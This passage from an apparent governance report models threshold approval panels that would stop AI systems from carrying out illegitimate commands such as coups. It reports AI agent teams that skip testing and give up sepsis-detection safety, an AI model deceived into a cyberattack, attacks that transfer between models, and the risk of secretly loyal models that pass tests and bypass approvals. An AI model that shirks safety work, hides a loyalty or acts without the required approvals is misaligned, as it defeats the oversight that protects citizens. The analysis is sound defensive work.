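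Bunn objected that this collapse depends on subtracting a fixed amount. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, protection peaks at 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, protection rises to nearly 100%. Bunn knew of no public data showing which curve is right, and added that guards may also become braver in larger groups, since some guards at US plants said they would run if outnumbered.

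For signers, the calculation can go the other way, from the benefit of a larger panel to the amount of carelessness that would cancel it. The 4-of-7 rule has a W of 0.00019 when a is 5%. The table shows how high a would have to be for larger panels, also with bare-majority thresholds, to be equally unsafe:

| Rule | Corruption probability that gives W = 0.00019 | Rise in a for each added signer |
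|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 5.0% | – |
| 5-of-9 | 7.2% | 20% |
| 6-of-11 | 9.3% | 17% |
| 11-of-21 | 16.7% | 9% |

The last column gives the proportional rise in *a* for each added signer. These rises compound, so at 20% each, two added signers take *a* from 5% to 5% × 1.2 × 1.2, or 7.2%. A nine-member panel is therefore safer than a seven-member one unless each new colleague makes everyone at least 20% more likely to approve an illegitimate command. For a panel of 21, a 9% rise per colleague is enough to cancel the benefit.

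Requiring more signatures from the same seven people leaves more room for carelessness. Moving from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7 still lowers W unless a more than doubles, to 10.2%, but a smaller rise removes much of the extra signature's value. If a rises to 7.5%, W under 5-of-7 is 0.00004, about seven times what it would be if signers stayed as careful as before.

These margins assume that signers are independent, and shirking may do more damage when they are not. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument and found that infiltrators made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking made guards less efficient and also worsened the damage from infiltrators. Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage to measure how the number of guards affects security. A government could similarly send test forgeries to panels of different sizes.

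### Two people checking the same command

Nuclear engineers have estimated how much a second checker helps since long before anyone proposed approval panels for AI. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. If N is the second checker's error rate when working independently, the formulas in the table give that person's error rate once the first checker has made a mistake. Suppose that each of two officials, working alone, would fail to notice a forged command 5% of the time:

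| Dependence | Second checker's error rate | With N = 0.05 | Chance that both miss the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.098 | 0.0049 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.19 | 0.0093 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.53 | 0.026 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

An independent second checker makes a missed forgery 20 times less likely, while one with high dependence on the first roughly halves the risk. The formulas for low, moderate and high dependence place the error rate a twentieth, a seventh and half of the way from N to 1. For two equally reliable people, these correspond to pairwise correlations of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5, so the ρ of 0.1 in the seven-signer example is between low and moderate dependence.

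Swain and Guttmann set these fractions by judgement rather than measurement. In a 1980 draft of the handbook, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they explained that they wanted "believable answers" for plant operations. They had tried a logarithmic scale, which made joint errors seem too rare, and four roughly equal divisions of the range, which put low dependence too far from independence. They called their values interim and doubted that anyone would fully resolve the problem.

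The formulas can also give different answers depending on who checks first. Suppose that, working alone, a judge misses 1% of forgeries and a minister misses 10%, and that dependence between them is high. If the judge checks first, the chance that both miss a forgery is 0.01 × 0.55, or 0.0055. If the minister checks first, it is 0.10 × 0.505, or about 0.051, which is about five times the judge's own error rate.

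Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, argue that this breaks the laws of probability, because two events cannot happen together more often than either happens alone. They propose measuring dependence against the highest chance of both signers erring that their two error rates allow, which gives a joint error probability of 0.0055 in either order. Their objection holds if the judge's overall error rate is 1%. But if following a careless minister makes the judge careless too, that rate is no longer 1%, and the order matters. In that case, a panel whose members see earlier approvals should ask its most careful members first.

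With more than two checkers, the later ones may be influenced more strongly. SPAR-H, a method that adapted THERP's formulas, treats a third consecutive error as at least moderately dependent and a fourth as highly dependent. If the second error has low dependence and the third moderate, four officials who each have N = 0.05 all miss a forgery with a probability of 0.05 × 0.098 × 0.19 × 0.53, or about 0.0005. That is 76 times the independent figure and almost the same as the urn model gives for four particular signers. The two results agree partly by luck, since neither set of numbers comes from data on officials.

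Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, say that analysts have overused the rule about repeated errors. They would apply it only to checkers who look over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example because the two trust each other and don't use a checklist. They say dependence persists when people keep the same mistaken picture of events, and that new information can break it, while a different crew or a long delay may not. For a government, this suggests that giving signers separate sources of evidence would help more than putting them in separate buildings.

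The commission's staff have since developed a method for identifying why one error would lead to another. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, tell analysts to check whether two tasks share equipment or purpose, timing, people, location or procedure. Only pairs that share none of these count as independent from the start. Two officials' approvals of the same command share at least a purpose, so an analyst would need specific grounds to treat them as independent.

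A quick version of the method adds an error probability for each link that remains. In an example in Kichline, Xing and Chang's *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), the added probability is 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3 when a first mistake makes the situation unfamiliar or misleading. If the second official has N = 0.05, the strongest link raises that official's error probability to 1 − 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.34. The chance that both officials miss the forgery is then 0.017, compared with 0.026 under THERP's high dependence. Two such links would raise the chance that both miss it to 0.027.

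The newer method makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it doesn't formally replace the older formulas, because the 2021 document is a research letter, not regulatory guidance. Both methods concern honest mistakes by plant staff, so they could help estimate how often a forgery deceives several signers, but not how often one disloyal official recruits another.

### Teams of AI agents

Replacing people with AI signers might not prevent shirking. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to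 choose how much safety to give up. Each team had eight programmers and a manager who divided the work.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models, but only 5 and 1 for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved when working alone, or in a team on another task, was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a new team.

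The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software and, when they saw that it was missing patients, less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and attempted a fix. They did not assign these behaviours at random, so the analysis cannot prove that they caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the difference, a share that was not statistically significant.

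The versions most like an approval panel, in which a programmer could finish a piece of work only after a reviewer approved it, did not reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, peer review by programmers and review by the manager, and also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. A government should therefore not assume that five AI approvals represent five thorough checks, even apart from the errors that copies of the same model share.

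Making one programmer the safety lead for the whole system, with power to change anyone's work, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety document written by the manager raised it by 15 points, and using both raised it by 32. On the news task, the safety lead alone made almost no difference on average, but using both closed about two thirds of the gap between teams and single agents.

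An approval panel could copy this by requiring one AI signer to test each command's likely effects from start to finish, against written criteria that every signer receives. That signer should still have only one vote. A lead with wide powers was an advantage in the experiment because every agent was trying to do the job, but plotters attacking a panel would obviously target such a lead first. The other signers might also check less if they knew that one of them had the testing duty, so a government would need to test the whole panel both with that signer working properly and with it compromised.

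## Inputs a government would have to estimate

The seven-signer example uses invented numbers, such as a = 0.05 and u = 0.10. A government would have to estimate its own for each class of command. The value of a can differ between classes because an official who would never sign an order to fire on protesters might readily sign one to loosen an AI model's safeguards. The value of u also changes with the signing window.

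### What vetting and fraud records measure

The best public record of officials who lost a government's trust comes from the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) lists its removals from 1975 to 1990. The programme removed between 2.6% and 5.0% of its members each year, about 4% on average, including 1,900 of 66,510 in 1990.

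The 4% removal rate would be a poor estimate of the corruption probability, a. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the removals, unsuitable character traits for 20%, courts martial and similar offences for 16%, poor attitude for 15%, alcohol for 11% and negligence for 8%. None of these categories shows whether the person would have carried out an illegitimate order. The rate also depends on policy. It fell to about 3% in the late 1980s, and Abrams thinks this was mainly because the armed forces had introduced drug testing and a zero-tolerance rule. Finally, the rate counts people who have been removed and can no longer sign anything, whereas a describes those who remain.

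Monitoring misses some of the people it is meant to find. In 1989 and early 1990, four men linked to one submarine base were involved in violent incidents. One killed himself on guard duty, and the other three killed seven people. All four had been certified as reliable. The navy later learned that one of them, a missile fire-control technician, was known to drink heavily and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. None of the four misused a nuclear weapon, so the cases are evidence about the limits of monitoring, not about the value of a.

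No newer series of removal figures seems to be public. The government probably has more recent ones, because the programme's manual, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015), includes a recommended format for an annual status report.

Removal rates are more useful for estimating u. If 3% of signers lose their certification each year and each post then stays empty for three months, vacancies add 0.0075 to u. Suspensions raise u further. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), a news site about security clearances, a suspension from the programme can last three months and be extended to a year.

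Studies of fraud at work cover misconduct more directly, but they start from people who committed it. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, reports on a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), in which 88% of fraudsters had passed background checks without a red flag. To estimate how much a clean check lowers the odds that someone is a fraudster, a government would also need the pass rate for honest employees. If that rate were 95%, a clean check would lower the odds by only 7%. This comparison still omits the applicants whom the checks kept out, so the study cannot establish that screening is useless.

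ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) reports a median loss almost six times as large when three or more people took part as when one person acted alone, and more than nine times as large for owners and executives as for employees. Groups may cause larger losses because accomplices help them get past controls that require several people, or larger opportunities may attract more people. Both comparisons matter for an approval panel because a plot among signers would involve several senior people.

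Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The share of these thefts that involved an insider is therefore 100%, but the corruption probability is closer to the chance that an insider would help a thief who asked. That chance could be tiny even if every successful thief had found a willing insider.

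### When the order comes from a superior

All these records describe people who broke their organisation's rules. Forethought expects AI-enabled coups to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. In such a coup, signers would face an illegitimate command from someone they normally obey, who may also have appointed them.

A reliability programme does not test for this. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, lists nine requirements for the nuclear programme, including a medical evaluation, continuous monitoring and an interview with the commander. The commander alone is accountable for judging whether a person is fit for duty. According to ClearanceJobs, a person can be removed if the certifying official, usually the commander, has lost confidence in them. A commander planning to misuse the weapons could therefore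 use the programme to remove the subordinates most likely to refuse.

A government must therefore estimate the value of a separately for each kind of person who might make an illegitimate attempt. Suppose outsiders make 90% of illegitimate attempts, and each signer has a 1% chance of approving one. The head of state makes the other 10%, and each signer has a 30% chance of approving one of those. The average chance is 3.9%, and putting that into the binomial formula for a 4-of-7 rule gives W = 0.00007. Calculating W for each kind of attempt and then taking the weighted average gives 0.0126, about 170 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the head of state's attempts, which succeed about one time in eight.

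The 30% figure is invented, and the evidence for a better one is poor. Montesinos bought 17 of the 69 opposition members of Peru's Congress, or 25%, and stopped because he needed no more, so the share who would have accepted was probably higher. But that was one legislature under a corrupt government, and he was buying political support, not signatures on a military order. A larger share of Milgram's volunteers obeyed without bribes, but they were following a stranger's instructions in a laboratory. Neither case gives a usable estimate for a particular panel, but together they make 1% hard to justify for an order from the top.

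### Unavailability and the length of the signing window

US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin entered hospital on January 1, 2024, with complications from cancer surgery, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Responsibilities and Actions Related to the Secretary of Defense* (2025). The next day he moved to an intensive care unit where he had no secure communications, and some of his authorities passed to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, until the evening of January 5. Hicks did not learn that he was in hospital until January 4, and neither she nor the department clearly understood that she was legally the acting secretary.

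Austin then took his authorities back while still in hospital. He underwent procedures under moderate sedation on January 6 and 8, and medical staff advised him to avoid tasks requiring full mental or physical ability for 24 hours after each. He did not transfer his authorities either time. An AI system that checked an official list of signers would have counted him as available.

Presidential policy required the department to telephone the White House within several minutes of the secretary's incapacitation and to report it formally within three hours, but the department missed both deadlines. The inspector general found no harm to operations but concluded that the risks to national defence had increased unnecessarily. The case suggests that a deputy on an approval panel reduces u only if the deputy has a working key, knows when to use it and learns promptly that the signer is unavailable.

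These absences also give a rough lower limit for u. Together with about 36 hours in December, when Austin had the original surgery, they add up to roughly a week, or 0.5% of a four-year term. The total leaves out another emergency in February 2024 and all the time he was asleep, in the air or slow to answer. The case is public only because it became a scandal, so other officials' absences may never have been reported.

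Short windows add a second source of unavailability. If u₀ is the chance that a signer is out of reach for a long time, and the others answer after a random delay that averages τ, a simple model for a window of length t is:

u = u₀ + (1 − u₀) · e^(−t/τ)

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With u₀ = 0.01 and an average delay of 20 minutes, the results for independent signers are:

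| Signing window | u | B under 4-of-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 30 minutes | 0.23 | 0.054 |
| 1 hour | 0.059 | 0.00037 |
| 3 hours | 0.010 | 0.0000004 |

Extending the window from 30 minutes to an hour makes a blocked command almost 150 times less likely, a bigger improvement than most changes to m or n could achieve. The probability in the last row is unrealistically low, because over three hours shared causes of absence would matter far more than chance delays. No public data appear to show how quickly ministers answer urgent requests. A government could measure this by sending signers unannounced test requests at all hours, including at weekends and when they are travelling.

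Such drills would measure u in peacetime, and no public record shows how much higher u would be under attack. Averaging u across the two conditions can understate the risk. Suppose that u is 0.05 in peacetime and 0.5 under attack, that one legitimate command in 20 comes during an attack, and that blocking one of those does 100 times as much harm as blocking a peacetime command. The average u is 0.0725, which gives a B of 0.0008 under 4-of-7. If each command is weighted by the harm of blocking it, B is 0.42, because half of the commands issued under attack would fail. A government in this position should treat commands under attack as a separate class with their own window, panel and threshold.

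War could also change a. Abrams quotes a description of the nuclear reliability programme as "a peacetime program" whose procedures might be impractical to follow in wartime. Using stand-in signers who have not been through the usual vetting could lower u but raise a.

### Causes that reach several signers

To account for shared causes, a government could begin by listing the people and events that could affect more than one signer. A block is a set of signers that one person or event can capture together. Signers may form a block because they are appointed by the same leader, work at one site, use one communications link, carry devices from one supplier or read the same briefing. Whoever captures a block of at least m signers can authorise anything, and losing a block of at least n − m + 1 signers stops every command.

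In the seven-signer panel, a head of state might be able to replace the attorney general, defence minister, army chief and agency head. Four loyal replacements could authorise any command under a 4-of-7 rule. Under 5-of-7 they would need a fifth signature, so whether that rule is safe depends on the auditor.

Laws that protect such officials do not always keep them in office. In one night in January 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who look for waste and misconduct inside US departments. They included Robert Storch, who had published the Austin findings nine days earlier. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals had broken a law requiring advance notice to Congress, but did not reinstate the officials. A ruling months after a dismissal would come too late if a panel's auditor had needed to refuse a command that week.

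President Ronald Reagan had also removed all the inspectors general on taking office in 1981, and later reappointed some of them. Congress created most of these posts in 1978 or later, and two of the eight presidencies that have begun since then started with a mass dismissal. With so few cases, the 95% range for the underlying chance is 3% to 65%. Dismissal affects u first. It affects a only if the leader can install replacements who sign whatever they receive, so the rules for filling vacancies matter as much as the rules for dismissal.

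The only counts of the other shared causes are for equipment, not officials. The usual error is to leave a cause off the list, which makes both W and B too low.

### AI advisers and AI signers

AI adds a shared cause of failure among signers that earlier governments did not have. If every signer asks the same AI system whether a command is lawful or what the intelligence shows, one mistake can mislead all of them. Someone could also design the system to mislead them. Forethought warns that developers or officials could make an AI system secretly loyal to one person, and that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems.

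No study appears to have measured how often one AI briefing deceives a whole panel of officials, but the effect on W is easy to calculate. If the shared adviser endorses 1% of illegitimate commands and each signer believes it 80% of the time, this alone gives a W of 0.0097 under 4-of-7 and 0.0058 under 6-of-7. Requiring two more signatures removes less than half of the risk because most signers believe the same false briefing.

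Using several AI models helps less if they make the same mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that they often do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

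Kohli converts the correlation ρ between n voters into a number of effective independent votes, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is 2.2 for the nine models. Human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions. If the human groups also had nine members, their correlations were between 0.07 and 0.15, a range that includes the 0.1 used in the seven-signer example. But those annotators were strangers labelling sentences, and ministers who share a leader could easily be more correlated.

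For seven AI signers with a = 0.05, a correlation of 0.39 in the beta-binomial model gives:

| Rule | W, independent | W, ρ = 0.1 | W, ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 0.00019 | 0.0067 | 0.033 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.000006 | 0.0016 | 0.020 |
| 6-of-7 | 0.0000001 | 0.00027 | 0.010 |
| 7-of-7 | 0.0000000008 | 0.000027 | 0.0038 |

A single AI signer would let through 5% of illegitimate commands, and a 4-of-7 panel of them would still let through 3.3%.

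Other tests support the same conclusion, although their numbers are not directly comparable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong, but this affects people as well as models.

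Pairwise figures can also understate how often the whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems that every model failed, and its 95% range is 3.0% to 8.1%. Any problem with a wrong official answer would also count as a shared failure.

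Buying AI signers from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The study also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so better AI signers may have a lower a but a higher ρ. Using several suppliers would still protect against a secret loyalty planted by one of them, which is why Forethought recommends it for military AI.

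Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of diversity. If two checkers are equally reliable, the chance that both accept an illegitimate command is:

a² + ρ · a · (1 − a)

One study read 15 models' judgements of true and false statements from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the chance that both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that chance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The study concludes that diversity matters less than accuracy.

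That conclusion may not fully apply to signers who seldom err. In the study, correlation accounted for about half of the shared errors. With a = 0.05 and ρ = 0.36, it accounts for 87%, and the chance that both signers accept an illegitimate command is 0.020. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this chance to 0.015. Halving a instead lowers it to 0.009, so improving accuracy is still better if the two changes cost the same.

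Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no answer key, which would suit a government with few agreed examples of illegitimate commands. The tester asks each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "this order is lawful" and "this order is unlawful". If two models each accept both statements, both have made a mistake. In one of their examples, two models share ten errors in 100 pairs of statements, and the test detects the six in which they contradict themselves. It misses the other four because the models are consistently wrong, so six is only a minimum. The same answers also give a maximum, which is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same statement. This maximum is loose because it includes every pair that both models get right.

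Almost all of these studies measure ordinary mistakes, and deliberate deception could produce stronger correlations. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025 in which the attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. An AI signer could be deceived in the same way. Attacks can also carry over from one company's model to another's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which attacks developed against one of Anthropic's models succeeded in 19% of attempts against an OpenAI model running without a reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the test and competes with OpenAI, but an outside company ran it.

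### Approval without scrutiny

The same article has the best current figures on how carefully people check AI agents' requests. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user before running certain commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, but most are probably harmless, so 97% can't be used as a value of a.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. In each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

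If seven signers approved illegitimate commands as often as these testers, a 4-of-7 rule would let through 99% of them and even a 7-of-7 rule would let through 36%. After 50 requests, a 7-of-7 rule would let through about 70%. These figures assume that signers decide independently, but no plausible correlation would make the 4-of-7 rule effective when each signer approves 86% of illegitimate commands.

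Officials approving a military command would surely take more care than testers working on someone else's project, where a mistake had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had a reason to publish poor results for human review, because it was promoting an automated check as the replacement. The fall from 17% to 5% is probably more relevant to governments than either figure, because it suggests that *a* rises with the number of requests.

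In Anthropic's figures, the automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and allowed 116. The testers had approved 110 of those 116, so requiring both approvals would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that went through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. A signer who approves nearly everything adds very little protection, however different that signer is from the others.

A government would also have to estimate how many commands need approval. Oktenli writes that a battlefield AI agent may make hundreds of small, linked decisions a minute, too many for any panel to read, and that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. Signers would therefore have to approve plans or limits instead of single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual requests. This gap suggests that people read plans, though they may also find more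 to dislike in them.

The stakes ratio also depends on the expected number of legitimate commands, which a government can estimate from exercises and past operations. The number of illegitimate attempts is much harder to estimate. Singh's dataset records about nine coup attempts a year worldwide between 1950 and 2000, but that rate is weak evidence of how often the leader of a stable democracy would try to misuse an AI system.

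Drills can measure one part of *a*, the chance that a signer is deceived, but not whether a signer would give in to a threat against a family member. If seven signers each receive one forged command a month for a year and never approve one, the 95% upper confidence limit on their average chance of being deceived is about 3.5%. This assumes that the 84 tests are independent and that real plotters would forge no better than the testers.

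### When the AI acts without the approvals

An approval rule protects only against commands that have to pass through it. The bypass probability, written e from here on, is the chance that the AI system acts on an illegitimate command although the required approvals are missing. If it does not, the plotters still succeed with probability W, so the total chance of success is:

e + (1 − e) × W

With a = 0.05 and a correlation of 0.1, the totals for two values of e are:

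| Rule | W | Total, e = 0.01 | Total, e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 0.0067 | 0.017 | 0.0068 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 0.0017 |
| 6-of-7 | 0.00027 | 0.0103 | 0.00037 |
| 7-of-7 | 0.000027 | 0.0100 | 0.00013 |

If e is 0.01, requiring seven signatures instead of six reduces the total by about 2% and raises the share of legitimate commands blocked from 18% to 43%. Halving e under the 6-of-7 rule would do far more good, cutting the total nearly in half without blocking any more legitimate commands.

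The bypass probability, e, also determines whether the system should exist. With bypass included, the expected loss is B + R × [e + (1 − e)W]. A government that never gives an AI system the ability to carry out the command loses 1, the value of all the legitimate commands. If R × e exceeds 1, the system is therefore not worth having at any threshold. At a stakes ratio (R) of 1,000, e must be below one in 1,000. Forbidding the command on paper would not remove the bypass risk, because a bypass would also get around the prohibition.

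Raising m could increase e, because people look for exceptions when approvals are slow. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. These programmers are allowed to do this, but officials would have a similar motive to demand an emergency exception if a strict rule blocked their urgent commands. In the table, going from 5-of-7 to 6-of-7 lowers W by 0.0013. If the stricter rule leads to an exception that adds more than that to e, a wrongful action becomes more likely.

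Evidence about e is scarce, and a successful test is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic describes an outside test in which none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models succeeded while the automated check was on. If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4%. But the test repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, and counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4%. The test also covers only one part of e, malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. A secret loyalty would be harder to find, since Forethought expects a system with one to behave well in tests.

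Oktenli points out that US policy requires human judgement over autonomous weapons "without supplying a mechanism". He proposes that a separate component, outside the AI model, check for authorisation before every serious action and stop the action if approval does not arrive in time. That design should lower e, but each missed deadline would block a command, so a government that adopts it needs a better estimate of u.

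### Asking experts

For most of these inputs, a government would have to rely on expert elicitation, a set procedure for turning specialists' judgement into probabilities. People who do this tend to be overconfident. In experiments published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer to factual questions, and the answer fell outside about 40% of the time. Experts also stay too close to the first number they hear and give too much weight to events that are recent or easy to picture. An official who remembers the Austin affair may overestimate the risk of illness and overlook the risk from shared communications links.

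The choice of experts can introduce a worse bias. Colleagues know the signers best but may not want to call a friend corruptible, and the leader whose misconduct the rule is meant to prevent may appoint the experts. Former officials and opposition nominees would depend less on the leader, and collecting answers separately and confidentially would keep one confident expert from swaying the others. The government could also ask each expert some questions whose answers are known, and give more weight to those whose ranges prove reliable. This checks how well experts judge uncertainty about events that have happened, which may not show how well they judge it for a coup using AI, since there has never been one.

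Experts should not have to estimate a correlation, since few people have an intuition for one. It would be easier to ask them about the whole panel: "If the head of state personally demanded an unlawful command, what is the chance that at least four of these seven would sign? What is the chance that at least five would, or all seven?" The answers give W directly, including any effects of shared loyalty.

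Averaging the experts' estimates too early discards the information in their disagreement. If three experts put a at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, the average is 0.087, which gives the 4-of-7 rule a W of 0.0016. Calculating W for each expert and then averaging gives 0.011, seven times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the most pessimistic expert's estimate. If that estimate might be right, the government should not obscure the risk by averaging it with the other two before calculating W.

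| Input | Best evidence | Quality | Likely error if used directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, deception by an outsider | Drills with forged commands | Fair, if a government runs them | Too low if real forgeries are better |
| a, bribes and threats | Removals from nuclear duty, fraud cases | Poor | Either direction, since neither measures a |
| a, order from a superior | Bribery in Peru, obedience experiments | Very poor | Too low if taken from vetting records |
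| u in peacetime | Unannounced drills, the Austin findings | Good from drills, poor from single cases | Too low if absences are hidden |
| u under attack | None public | Very poor | Too low if taken from peacetime |
| Mass dismissal | US inspectors general, 1981 and 2025 | Poor, with two cases | Either direction |
| Shared site, link or device | Engineering records | Poor for officials | Too low if a cause is missing from the list |
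| One AI briefing every signer | No direct measurement | Very poor | Too low if signers count as independent |
| Correlated errors between AI models | Several studies from 2025 and 2026 | Good for ordinary questions | Too low for deliberate deception |
| Approval without scrutiny | Anthropic's test of 1,053 people | Fair for programmers, poor for officials | Probably too high |
| Number of legitimate commands | Exercises and past operations | Fair | Too low if AI acts in many small steps |
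| Number of illegitimate attempts | Records of past coups | Poor | Either direction |
| e | Attack tests on AI agents | Poor | Too low, because tests miss unknown weaknesses |

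## A worked decision with uncertain inputs

Suppose that a government must set the threshold for one class of command, such as deploying autonomous weapons inside the country. Seven signers approve these commands, and four of them owe their posts to one leader. All the inputs are illustrative:

| Input | Starting value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| c, the chance that the leader captures all four appointees | 0.02 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
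| a₀, each signer's corruption probability otherwise | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| u, each signer's unavailability probability | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| R, the stakes ratio | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 |

### A block of four

If the leader captures the four appointees, an illegitimate command needs only m − 4 more signatures from the other three signers. If not, it needs m corrupted signers out of seven, who fail independently. For m of four or more:

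W = c × P(at least m − 4 of 3 corrupted) + (1 − c) × P(at least m of 7 corrupted)

Under a 5-of-7 rule, the chance that at least one of the three outsiders is corrupted is 1 − 0.97³, or 0.087. Multiplying by 0.02 gives 0.0017. The second term adds only 0.0000005, so almost all the risk comes from the leader. The results for each threshold are:

| Rule | W | B | Expected loss at R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
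| 3-of-7 | 0.021 | 0.00018 | 20.8 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.020 | 0.0027 | 20.0 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0017 | 0.026 | 1.77 |
| 6-of-7 | 0.00005 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 7-of-7 | 0.0000005 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Each appointee's overall corruption probability is 0.049, and each outsider's is 0.03. The independent model, which uses 0.05 for every signer, gives the 5-of-7 rule a W of 0.000006. The block makes a wrongful authorization about 290 times as likely, although no signer is more likely to be corrupted than in that model.

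The threshold must exceed the size of the largest block. In this example, 4-of-7 is not the best rule at any value of R. It blocks more legitimate commands than 3-of-7 and gives almost no extra protection, because a captured block supplies exactly four signatures.

This is also why the threshold can't be found by adding signatures one at a time until the next is not worth requiring. At R = 2, requiring a fourth signature alone is not worthwhile, but requiring both a fourth and a fifth cuts the expected loss from 0.042 to 0.029. Li and Hai point out that the one-at-a-time test can fail when signers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, so they calculate and compare the losses for every threshold.

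The leader's four appointees can authorise any command if m is four or less, and can stop any command by refusing to sign if m is four or more. To prevent both, a panel needs at least 2b + 1 signers, where b is the size of the captured block. For a block of four, the smallest such panel uses a 5-of-9 rule.

If the captured appointees refused every legitimate command, B would rise by up to 0.02 under each rule from 4-of-7 upwards, which would not change the order of the rules in the table. But this average does not show the risk to the commands that matter most. For example, the appointees would have a reason to block an order for the weapons to stand down after the leader has lost an election.

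L2BEAT, which assesses cryptocurrency networks built on Ethereum, describes the same weakness in its *Stages update*. It found that the foundation behind one network could have stolen all the funds in the network's bridge by submitting a false record and waiting seven days. A council could cancel the record if ten of its thirteen members agreed, so the foundation needed to bribe only four members to do nothing. Under a 13-of-13 rule, it would have needed to bribe only one. A government should therefore set a separate, lower threshold for orders that only halt an AI system. Under a 2-of-7 rule, the three outsiders could stop the weapons 97% of the time without any of the leader's appointees, although plotters could also halt a legitimate operation more easily.

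### A block with a hidden member

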